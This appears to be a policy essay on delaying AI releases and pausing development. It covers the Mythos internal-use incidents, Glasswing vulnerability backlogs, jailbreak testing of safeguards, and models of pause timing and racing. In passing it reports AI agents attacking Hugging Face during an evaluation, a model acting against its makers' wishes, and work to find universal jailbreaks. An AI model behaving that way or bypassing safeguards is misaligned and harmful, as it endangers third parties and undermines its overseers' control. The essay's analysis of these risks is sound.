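Only some ways of learning about a model require a public release. Anthropic ran a 24-hour safety review before it let staff use Mythos widely. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff gave the model long tasks on real computers. This supports OpenAI's claim that tests can't replace use. But a few thousand users inside a company may be enough to reveal such behaviour, and Anthropic's outside pilot users reported no serious incidents.

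News of the danger from Mythos was also enough to make institutions start some of their preparation before they could use the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, claims that the project prompted many other organisations to check their own code with public models. Anthropic has an interest in that claim, but President Trump also ordered a classified test of models' cyber capabilities on 2 June, a week before the public had a Mythos-class model.

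Safeguards are harder to judge without a release. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards to anyone who could break its safeguards. In over 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, though Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one. Three days after the launch, the government acted on Amazon's report of a jailbreak. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so it might have found the problem without a public release. Still, the episode suggests a company learns about weaknesses in its safeguards quickly once many more people have a reason to test them.

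Outsiders also cannot learn from an announcement how a model will change a lawyer's work or a pupil's homework. The first premise is therefore right about slow, social effects and about safeguards, but it is too strong when applied to a specific threat that experts can describe.

### How the gap grows

Anthropic kept working while the public waited, and by 9 June it had Mythos 5, which it described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at 40% of the price. Withholding a model can even help a company's research, because chips that don't serve customers can run experiments. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks unless it had enough computing capacity. Lifland and colleagues' proposal for enforcing a pause would instead slow research by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

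The capability gap between a company's finished and released models equals the length of the delay multiplied by the speed of progress. Mozilla's figures imply progress of about 2 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a delay of three and a half months produces a gap of 7 points. If the company delays every model by the same amount and progress is steady, the gap stays at 7 points and the public sees the same steps, only later.

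The gap grows if delays get longer or progress speeds up. If Anthropic's progress has become 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates, the gap would widen from 7 points to about 13 with no change in the delay. The third premise therefore holds in 2026 mainly because of acceleration, and a delay that was harmless in 2024 may be harmful now.

A bigger gap doesn't necessarily lead to a bigger jump, either. While Mythos was private, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so the public kept receiving smaller improvements. A large jump becomes likely if the company releases nothing in between, or if a rival suddenly releases an equally capable model.

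Outsiders also can't see a gap between a company's internal and released models until someone reveals it. In spring 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Two months later, only a limited group inside the company could use that model.

Fable 5 shows that a company can give the public most of a model's abilities while holding some back. Its classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests, pass questions about cybersecurity, and most questions about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions never triggered this switch. The public could learn what a Mythos-class model does in office work and programming without getting its full hacking skills.

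### Who holds the power

During the months it kept the model private, Anthropic accumulated a list of previously unknown software flaws that could be used to break into other people's computers. On 22 May it had yet to report 827 confirmed serious flaws to the software's maintainers. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used such flaws itself. Nothing suggests that it did, but everyone else had to rely on its good intentions and its ability to keep the list from being stolen.

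A public release would have ended that monopoly, but it would have been a poor remedy because criminals would have gained the capability too. Partner access spread the capability to about 200 organisations, but Anthropic chose them, and the named launch partners are nearly all large American companies. A foreign bank outside the project could benefit only from the patches the partners published.

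The fourth premise is more convincing for AI research than for hacking. If a model can run most of a laboratory's research, a few executives and officials may know months before anyone else how fast AI is about to improve. People who have used a similar model are better placed to notice and object. But they also need to know about the research, and a company could tell them by publishing its internal measurements without releasing the model.

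### Danger inside the company

The fifth premise has the best evidence. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents while its staff used Mythos, nearly all with early versions. It admitted that when it began using those versions, it had not known how much risk they posed. OpenAI was similarly surprised by its long-running model. Delaying the public release would have prevented none of this. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while a system was grading them, so customers did not cause that attack either.

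None of these incidents came close to a takeover, and Anthropic still judged the overall risk from Mythos acting against its makers' wishes "very low, but higher than for previous models". But the incidents do show where scrutiny was missing. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking the model before widespread internal use, and the public then waited 15 weeks.

In a footnote, the author proposes that once models can do nearly all AI research, companies should release each one to the public before using it for research themselves. This would remove the companies' private head start and let outsiders see each new model in less critical settings first. But early versions of Mythos misbehaved in ways that only real use revealed, and under this rule some of those failures would have happened on customers' computers. The author also concedes that internal use may help a company assess a model's goals.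 A longer and stricter review before internal use would reduce the danger of that use without experimenting on customers.

For the same reason, the author is wary of several laws. California's SB 53 requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027. The author suspects that such rules may do more harm than good, but is "far from confident". That suspicion seems too strong, because a company can write the report while it prepares the launch. A better criticism is that the report may come months after the risky use began, which legislators could fix by setting an earlier deadline.

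### What defenders did with their head start

A delay may do more good than harm if selected defenders can prepare before the public gets access. But *Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that limited access "misses out on most of the benefits" of a public release. Project Glasswing is the first real test of that guess.

Partners that owned their code did well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Most partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in the first month.

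Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the early counts of reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest. The November counts include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
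| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog alone. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, since maintainers may fix some flaws without telling anyone, and the more than 3,000 reports sent without an independent check may include false alarms. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

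A longer delay would not have made open-source software safe. Too few people were available to check and repair code, and neither a longer wait nor a wider release of Mythos would have added more. Open-weight models catch up on cyber skills in six or seven months, so Anthropic had already used about half of the adaptation buffer when it released Fable 5.

Wider access did help companies that could repair their own programs. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times the project's known open-source patches by November. The comparison favours the business customers, who didn't have to rely on volunteers or coordinate disclosure, and Anthropic didn't publish how serious their flaws were. Even so, it supports the AI Futures Project's point that a public model lets far more defenders take part.

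Outsiders could check little of this at the time. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had a patch and that Anthropic answered questions about the data with "trust us". Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. It published a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets people confirm later that nobody has altered the details but doesn't show whether the finding is important.

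When more details appeared, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with those the software's maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patches when its detailed list showed 202. His employer sells information about software flaws, but his comparison uses Anthropic's own data. During the private months, then, the public could not tell how dangerous Mythos was, and a government deciding how long to restrict it would have relied heavily on the company's judgement.

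### Misuse by the public

Releasing a dangerous model also gives it to criminals. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay reduces misuse in the short term, but argues that its effect over one to five years is unclear and that it probably makes misuse worse in the long term. One reason is that society learns about the risks through iterative release, which also brings in more defenders. Another is that the worst weapons may come from future superintelligent systems, in which case a well-prepared society matters more than any particular cyber defence.

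This reply is weakest for ordinary crime. The author argues that Mythos posed little risk of a global catastrophe, which is probably true, but a much smaller harm can still justify a delay. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime may cost the world around $500 billion a year. If releasing Mythos without safeguards in February had raised that by 5% for 15 weeks, the extra damage would have been about $7 billion. The 5% is only an illustration, but the author offers no alternative estimate. The long-term argument also relies on a forecast about superintelligence to discount harms that criminals could do now.

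The author also considers the opposite strategy, in which companies always keep public models well behind private ones to give defenders the longest possible head start. The author objects that this would be expensive and require great discipline, and that it could end in a sudden jump in publicly available capabilities. That risk is serious because the companies maintaining the gap don't control open-weight developers or thieves.

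Anthropic used the delay to build safeguards as well as to patch software. On 22 May it stated that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards to release such models. Eighteen days later, it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position. Anthropic's announcements don't show whether the new classifiers were nearly ready in May or the company lowered its standard. Anthropic added further cybersecurity safeguards after the government's intervention, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

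Safeguards can also do harm. Anthropic reports that its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. Outside biologists got a model that routed most of their questions to Opus 4.8, though Anthropic planned to admit a few of them to a special programme. If the tenfold figure is even roughly right, this restriction may eventually delay new drugs for patients, but withholding the whole model from everyone would do more harm.

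### Help for rival laboratories

The author thinks the biggest drawback of public release may be that rivals can use the model in their own AI research. They can also distil it, which means training their own model on its answers. Either would bring more powerful AI sooner and shrink the leader's advantage. If access to a better model made a rival's research 25% faster for three and a half months, the rival would gain almost a month.

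The author replies that the benefits of release probably outweigh this, and that companies can block some of these uses. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, look for attempts at distillation. But an engineer at a rival laboratory who asks for help with ordinary code looks much like any other programmer, and the author doesn't estimate how much of the problem a filter could solve, so the objection remains largely unanswered. It is strongest when a model is much better at research than anything rivals have, which is also when the private gap is most dangerous.

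### The price of a week

Delay costs the company money as well. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later took a post at OpenAI, explained in June 2026 that a company recovers much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and prices fall (quoted in Willison, 2026). Every week of delay shortens that period. Ball added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies that a government approves.

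According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to around 20 approved companies. It opened the model to the public 13 days later. If a model earns most of its money in six months, that delay used up about 7% of the period. A 15-week delay would use up more than half, though Anthropic could sell its other models in the meantime.

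Delay harms society less than it harms the company, because some customers buy from a rival instead. A company that delays alone has a shorter profitable period because its competitors still catch up on schedule, whereas a rule that delays every company equally mostly moves that period to a later date. Ball's point is therefore strongest against improvised restrictions on single companies, like those the US government imposed that June.

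His argument is also in tension with the second premise. If delays greatly reduce revenue, companies will eventually have less to spend on the next model, and holding back releases will slow development after all. Nobody has measured this effect. It is probably small for a delay of a few weeks, because a company like Anthropic or OpenAI can draw on investors' money.

### Delay as a first step

Delaying a release might also make it easier to slow development later. The author calls this "very possible" and asks only that people who support a delay for this reason admit it, at least to themselves. The request is fair, but it leaves open whether the strategy works.

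The companies' behaviour in 2026 gives it some support. The model that Anthropic kept from the public was also the first to go through its review before internal use. OpenAI paused internal use of a model in the following months, and by November its leaders were proposing limits on superintelligence. But the companies may have taken these steps more because of what the models did than because of any earlier delay.

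The US government's two restrictions in June limited who could use finished models, and neither stopped a company from building its next model. Three months later, President Trump rejected a general slowdown.

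## When slowing development helps and when it backfires

A general slowdown would delay the building of the next model, which the release restrictions did not. The idea became a public issue in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory stopped.

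Critics argued that a pause could do harm even if the laboratories obeyed it. Progress might jump once the pause ended, or the pause might become permanent. Worse actors might be in control when development resumed, and people whom AI could have saved would die in the meantime.

### Overhang

During a pause on training, engineers can still design better chips, and researchers can still find methods that get more out of each one. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it grows by 15% during a six-month pause and sixteenfold during a ten-year one. If governments then lift the pause all at once, laboratories can use these improvements immediately, and the public faces one large jump in AI capabilities instead of many small ones.

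Companies would probably also keep buying chips during a pause. The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, so a laboratory that kept expanding at that pace through a one-year pause would restart with four times as much. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that this need not cause a sudden jump in capabilities. A laboratory that devoted half its computing power to capability research before the pause could follow its old schedule, a year late, by devoting an eighth of its new total. But someone would have to enforce that limit, and political support for the rules may have run out by then.

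Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, adds that there is little overhang today, because developers already use new methods about as soon as the available chips allow. A pause would therefore create a problem that does not yet exist. Some supporters of a pause reply that any overhang would matter little compared with the acceleration that comes when AI does the research itself. That may be true, but a laboratory with four times the computing power could also run four times as many AI systems doing research. The overhang argument is serious against a pause of many years that ends abruptly, but it was fairly weak against the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

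### A pause that never ends

Some moratoriums have been short. Biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under agreed rules about two years later. Others have turned into lasting bans. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what was meant to be three months. It never restarted them, and it closed its last reactor in 2023.

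An AI pause could go the same way if its end depended on proof of safety. Nobody knows how to prove that a capable model isn't hiding its intentions, so a law that demanded proof might keep the pause going for decades. The overhang would grow in the meantime and make governments more reluctant to restart. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points to a simpler danger. People fear imminent harms much more than distant ones, so each time the date for going ahead arrives, they may postpone it.

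A long pause would also become harder to enforce over time. Suppose a ban makes computing ten times as expensive. If prices keep halving every two and a half years, hardware progress cancels the effect in about eight years. Better algorithms could cancel it sooner. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months, a rate that would offset the tenfold price rise in two and a half years. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers and ever more researchers, and some opponents of a pause fear that this would end in a global police state.

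These fears partly cancel out. If a country can get rich by defying the pause, some country probably will, and the pause will not be permanent. It could be permanent only if governments built the surveillance state, which most have strong reasons to refuse. The pause is more likely to fail by restraining the more careful countries just long enough for the others to overtake them.

### Restarting from a worse position

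Leicht fears this failure most, and raised it in response to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop the construction of data centres. He thinks the conditions of AI development have been lucky so far. It depends on huge data centres, so governments can see who is doing it. Several private companies lead, rather than a government or a monopoly, and liberal democracies control most of the supply chain. He argues that a pause would crash the AI market, and that perhaps none of these conditions would still hold when development resumed.

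Leicht also doubts that Congress would pass the kind of pause that safety advocates want. Its most important part, an enforceable treaty, is also the hardest to achieve. Many of the votes would have to come from politicians worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. With elections approaching, these politicians would accept the domestic ban and leave the treaty for later, and money, chips and talent would move abroad. The bill tries to prevent this with export controls on chips, but he objects that supply chains can shift over time and that other countries already have chips they could pool.

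Defenders of a pause reply that Leicht treats it as merely rearranging the situation, when its purpose is to improve the situation before development resumes. They also care less about who leads, because if nobody can control the most advanced systems, it hardly matters which country builds them first. Leicht would begin with transparency rules, then add independent audits, and finally fix whatever the audits revealed with "surgical policy interventions". Defenders of a pause find this plan incomplete because it leaves out what a government should do if the audits reveal that only a general halt would be safe.

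Leicht has the stronger case against a long pause by one country. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A two-year national pause would give up the lead and leave the world with the same dangerous systems. His argument is much weaker against a pause of a few months, or one that the rival joins.

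His political forecast has proved less accurate. He expected the idea of a pause to stay on the fringes of both parties, but the wish to slow down has since spread to the AI companies themselves. After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, Axios reported.

### People who die during the delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Suppose a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would prevent all these deaths. Then 62 million people would die during a year's delay who could have been saved. Reducing by 0.75 percentage points the chance that AI kills everyone would save as many lives on average. For people now alive, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces that chance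 by more than about 0.75 points.

The exact break-even is slightly lower, because people killed by AI wouldn't benefit from its medical advances. If a 20% risk remains after the delay, the break-even is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 percentage points. It is also lower if AI can do less for medicine. If AI could prevent only a third of deaths, a cut in risk of about a quarter of a percentage point would be enough.

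Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, now uses this kind of reasoning to argue against long delays. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. By the acceptable-risk formula, with years of life in place of utility, launching at once is worthwhile at any risk of extinction below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

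That model compares superintelligence now with superintelligence never. A second model lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed fraction each year and asks how long to wait. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ is the rate with it, and r measures how fast the risk declines. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at 0.07%. The table applies his formula.

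| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 20% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months | Wait 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 3.2 years | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 7.3 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless when safety research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough when it works very fast. The longest waits make sense when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace.

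The model's annual death rate of 2.5% makes its recommended delay too short. That rate assumes that people have 40 years left on average and are equally likely to die in each year, but most deaths come late in life. At that rate, 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years, whereas the real share is about 8%. With realistic death rates, a society facing a 20% risk that falls by a fifth each year should wait about eight years instead of three, until the risk is around 3%. So even if only people now alive count, a delay of several years can be worthwhile.

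The best date for superintelligence also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has a yearly risk of death of about 0.07% and loses almost nothing by waiting. An 80-year-old with a yearly risk of 5% should accept a delay only if it cuts the risk from AI by several percentage points. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have reason to want superintelligence sooner, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would also mean an earlier date.

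Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this reckless. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the calculation as one view to be weighed against others in a "moral parliament". That is a reasonable use for it, but a government that acted on the 97% would be ignoring those other views.

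### People not yet born

Haggstrom also objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says in its preface that an analysis including them was planned but "might never get done".

Counting future people greatly lowers the break-even. Suppose ten times as many people will live in the future as are alive now, if humanity survives. Extinction would then mean the loss of eleven times as many lives, while a year's delay would still mean the loss of 62 million. The break-even falls from 0.75 points to 0.75/11, or about 0.07. If today's risk is 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the best wait grows from about eight years to about seventeen. If future people outnumber those alive now by a thousand to one, the break-even is less than a thousandth of a point.

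Even then, further delay may stop being worthwhile while the risk from AI is still falling. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a war or pandemic destroys humanity, and that superintelligence would remove this danger. Another year's delay is then worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points, however many future people one counts.

The two moral views disagree less about the near future than the 97% figure suggests. On both views, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from 20% to 16%. They conflict when the delay would reduce the risk by only a few tenths of a percentage point, and nobody knows how large the reduction would be.

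### Danger per month and danger per step

These calculations treat superintelligence as a single launch, but laboratories build a series of models, and each may be dangerous both when it first appears and for as long as anyone uses it. State hazard is the danger that accrues for each month spent at a level of capability, like the danger of living beside a volcano. Step hazard accrues with each advance to a new level, like the danger of each step across a minefield. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) used a similar distinction to show that waiting prolongs exposure to existing dangers but gives people more time to make the new technology safe.

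Suppose a laboratory will build ten more generations of AI. Each new generation adds a hazard of 0.03, and each month adds 0.002, whichever generation has been reached. With a new generation every two months, the ten generations add 0.30 and the 20 months add 0.04, for a total of 0.34. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard, so here it is about 29%. If the laboratory goes half as fast, the generations still add 0.30, but the 40 months add 0.08, and the probability rises to about 32%.

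Slowing down can be worse than doing nothing if nobody uses the time well. But if research during the extra months halves every hazard, the total hazard falls to 0.19 and the probability to about 17%.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for delay

Gan builds a larger model from these parts. The hazard in any month is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, v is the speed of progress, and S is safety knowledge. Knowledge is a stock, which means that what researchers learn from one model goes on protecting people from later ones. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

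The scenario runs from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A regulator wants to promise a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling would keep the combined hazard from three leading companies from ever exceeding about 4.9% a month. The deadline would keep any level of capability from arriving more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake.

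Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the work takes more than 30 months, and no rule can keep the hazard under the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

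Gan proposes that companies first put all their computing power into safety research for a year. They then follow the original development schedule with an eighth of their computing power, which is much larger by then, and continue to use the rest for safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at that threshold and 2% at the assumed productivity, compared with 75% at full speed in the basic scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

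Despite that average, the start would be very hard, because customers get nothing for the first 30 months. Hospitals and lawmakers could not learn from using the models, and the gap between the companies' internal models and public ones would be enormous. The companies' computing power would also have to keep doubling every six months without any income from customers. A milder version looks more practical. Companies learn for seven and a half months and then give customers about 39% of their computing power, which reduces services over five years by 4.1%. The chance of catastrophe is again 8%, but only if safety research is as productive as assumed, with no margin for error.

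The 18 months, the 75% and the year of permitted delay are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from another of the project's judgements, that strict outside assessment of companies' safety would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. To reach 40%, a month of ordinary safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, and nobody has measured how much it actually removes. The model also assumes that early lessons remain useful. If half of that knowledge became useless as AI models improved, the learn-first policy would fail even if safety research were as productive as assumed.

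If safety research achieves nothing, a slowdown can backfire here, as in the simpler example. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power delays the end of the scenario by a year but raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because companies spend longer at every level. A one-year pause at the very start would still lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, because of overhang. Companies wait while their models are fairly safe, then use their additional computing power to pass quickly through the dangerous levels. This assumes that going twice as fast only doubles the monthly step hazard. If haste also makes each step more dangerous, as people who worry about overhang believe, the benefit may vanish.

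The model also helps explain the fear of an endless pause. If safety research is less productive than expected, a rule that fixes the length of the delay leads to more danger, while a rule that fixes the level of danger leads to a longer delay. Under Gan's ceiling, the required delay rises from 12 months to 25 if research is half as productive as assumed, and to 52 if it is a quarter as productive. A government that promises both low risk and a short pause may therefore be unable to keep both promises.

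### Slowing now or later

Amodei thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023. Models then had little ability to act coherently in the world or deceive people, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

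Bostrom would generally wait even longer before slowing down. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the first system capable of general intelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before wide deployment.

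Other people want to pause as soon as possible. They doubt that governments can stop at exactly the right moment, since negotiating a treaty and learning to inspect data centres may take years. Continuing will also become more tempting as AI becomes more valuable. A model that can speed up safety research will probably speed up capability research even more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. A first pause would also make a second one easier by showing that pausing is possible.

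That last claim is doubtful. Governments learned a lot from the Covid-19 pandemic, but many people came to resent the restrictions. Bostrom warns that a pause that later seems pointless could make people less willing to accept another when it is needed. Events in 2026 also weaken the claim that stopping always takes years. The Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's newest models off the market three days after their launch, and OpenAI paused its own training after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios. But it is much easier to stop one company for a few weeks than to hold several countries to a year-long pause.

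In Gan's model, part of this dispute depends on how much more productive safety research becomes as AI models improve and how much of what researchers learn early remains useful. The table gives the best time to begin a 12-month pause in which companies move computing power from capability research to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that remains useful | Best month to begin | Chance of catastrophe (75% without a pause) |
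|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 27% |

Waiting for better models before pausing helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, waiting only lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, from 30% with an immediate pause.

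A late pause also requires precise timing. Under the assumptions in the last row and a looser ceiling of 15% a month, the pause must begin between months 13.5 and 15.8, a window of about ten weeks. An earlier pause doesn't let researchers learn enough to make the final models safe, and a later one begins after companies have exceeded the ceiling. This supports doubts that anyone can stop at the last moment, although the width of the window depends on the scenario's guesses.

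The results don't show that the 2023 letter was right, because the scenario begins with AI that fully automates software engineering, and GPT-4 was far from that. People would probably have learned less from safety research on GPT-4, and more of that research would be out of date by now, so Amodei seems right about 2023.

Gan's model gives less support to Bostrom's advice to hurry until general intelligence arrives. In Bostrom's calculations, most of the danger from AI comes at its launch, whereas in Gan's model it builds up while companies develop and use their systems. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, which fits Gan's model better. If danger does build up this way, the best time to slow down may be around when AI takes over most of the work of building its successors, and AI already does most of the coding at Anthropic.

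## Why no company or country slows down alone

A company that knew the best moment to slow down would still have to guess what its rivals would do. If they carried on, it would lose customers and influence, and the public would face more powerful AI almost as soon as if the company had not slowed down. When every company reasons this way, the result can be a coordination failure. The companies end up with an outcome that all of them like less than one they could have reached together, and none can fix it alone. This can happen for different reasons, which call for different solutions.

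### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs look like this, with A's first in each pair.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains by going fast. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if B is fast. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2, although both would have got 3 by being careful. Trust doesn't help, because A would go fast even if it were certain that B would be careful. Someone has to change the payoffs. A fine of 1.5 for going fast would be enough, since A would then get 2.5 instead of 3 by going fast if B is careful, and 0.5 instead of 1 if B is fast.

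The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, makes joint care worth more and a solo sprint worth less.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A is fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, care is worth 1 + 3q to A and speed is worth 2 + q, so A should be careful whenever q is above one half. Inspectors who can show each company that the other is being careful are enough, without any fines. But two companies that distrust each other can stay fast indefinitely, even though each would prefer that both be careful.

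The prisoner's dilemma is easier to escape when it is repeated. Suppose the companies choose again every month, and each threatens to go fast forever once it catches the other going fast. A company that cheats then gets 4 a month until its rival notices and 2 a month afterwards, instead of the 3 a month it would get if both kept going slowly. If each month counts 90% as much as the one before, a company gains from cheating only if it can hide it for at least seven months. A long gap between internal and public models makes hiding easier. The threat also fails if the winner of the race gains so much power that there is no next round.

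### One mistake among five

Laboratories that share the same goals and gain nothing from being first can still release a model too soon. Suppose five laboratories could each release a model that would cause a disaster, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty laboratories, it is 88%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. Open-weight models are the clearest case in AI, because once one developer publishes a model, nobody can recall it, no matter how many others held theirs back.

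Inspectors are little help here, since the laboratory that goes ahead isn't cheating. Pooling judgement works better. If the five laboratories had to follow a majority vote, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 0.9%, assuming their errors are independent. But if all five rely on the same flawed test, they will be wrong together, and the chance of a wrong release will be 10% with or without a vote.

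The same arithmetic applies in reverse when many parties hold a veto. If any one of five governments can block a safe and useful model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. A treaty that let development resume only when every member agreed would have this flaw, so a pause could continue after it was no longer needed.

### Which game are the companies playing?

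In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did, a situation known in game theory as an assurance game. The exchange is weak evidence for this, because neither man gave anything up by answering as he did.

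*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, works out when the companies would have such preferences. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss if AI destroys everyone, and p the probability that whoever builds superintelligence fails to control it. If nobody builds it, nothing changes. If the rival is going to build it anyway, joining in offers a chance of winning, so a company should race. But if the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when

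p > W/(W + D).

The race is an assurance game above that probability and a prisoner's dilemma below it. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay describes a ratio of nine as conservative and notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

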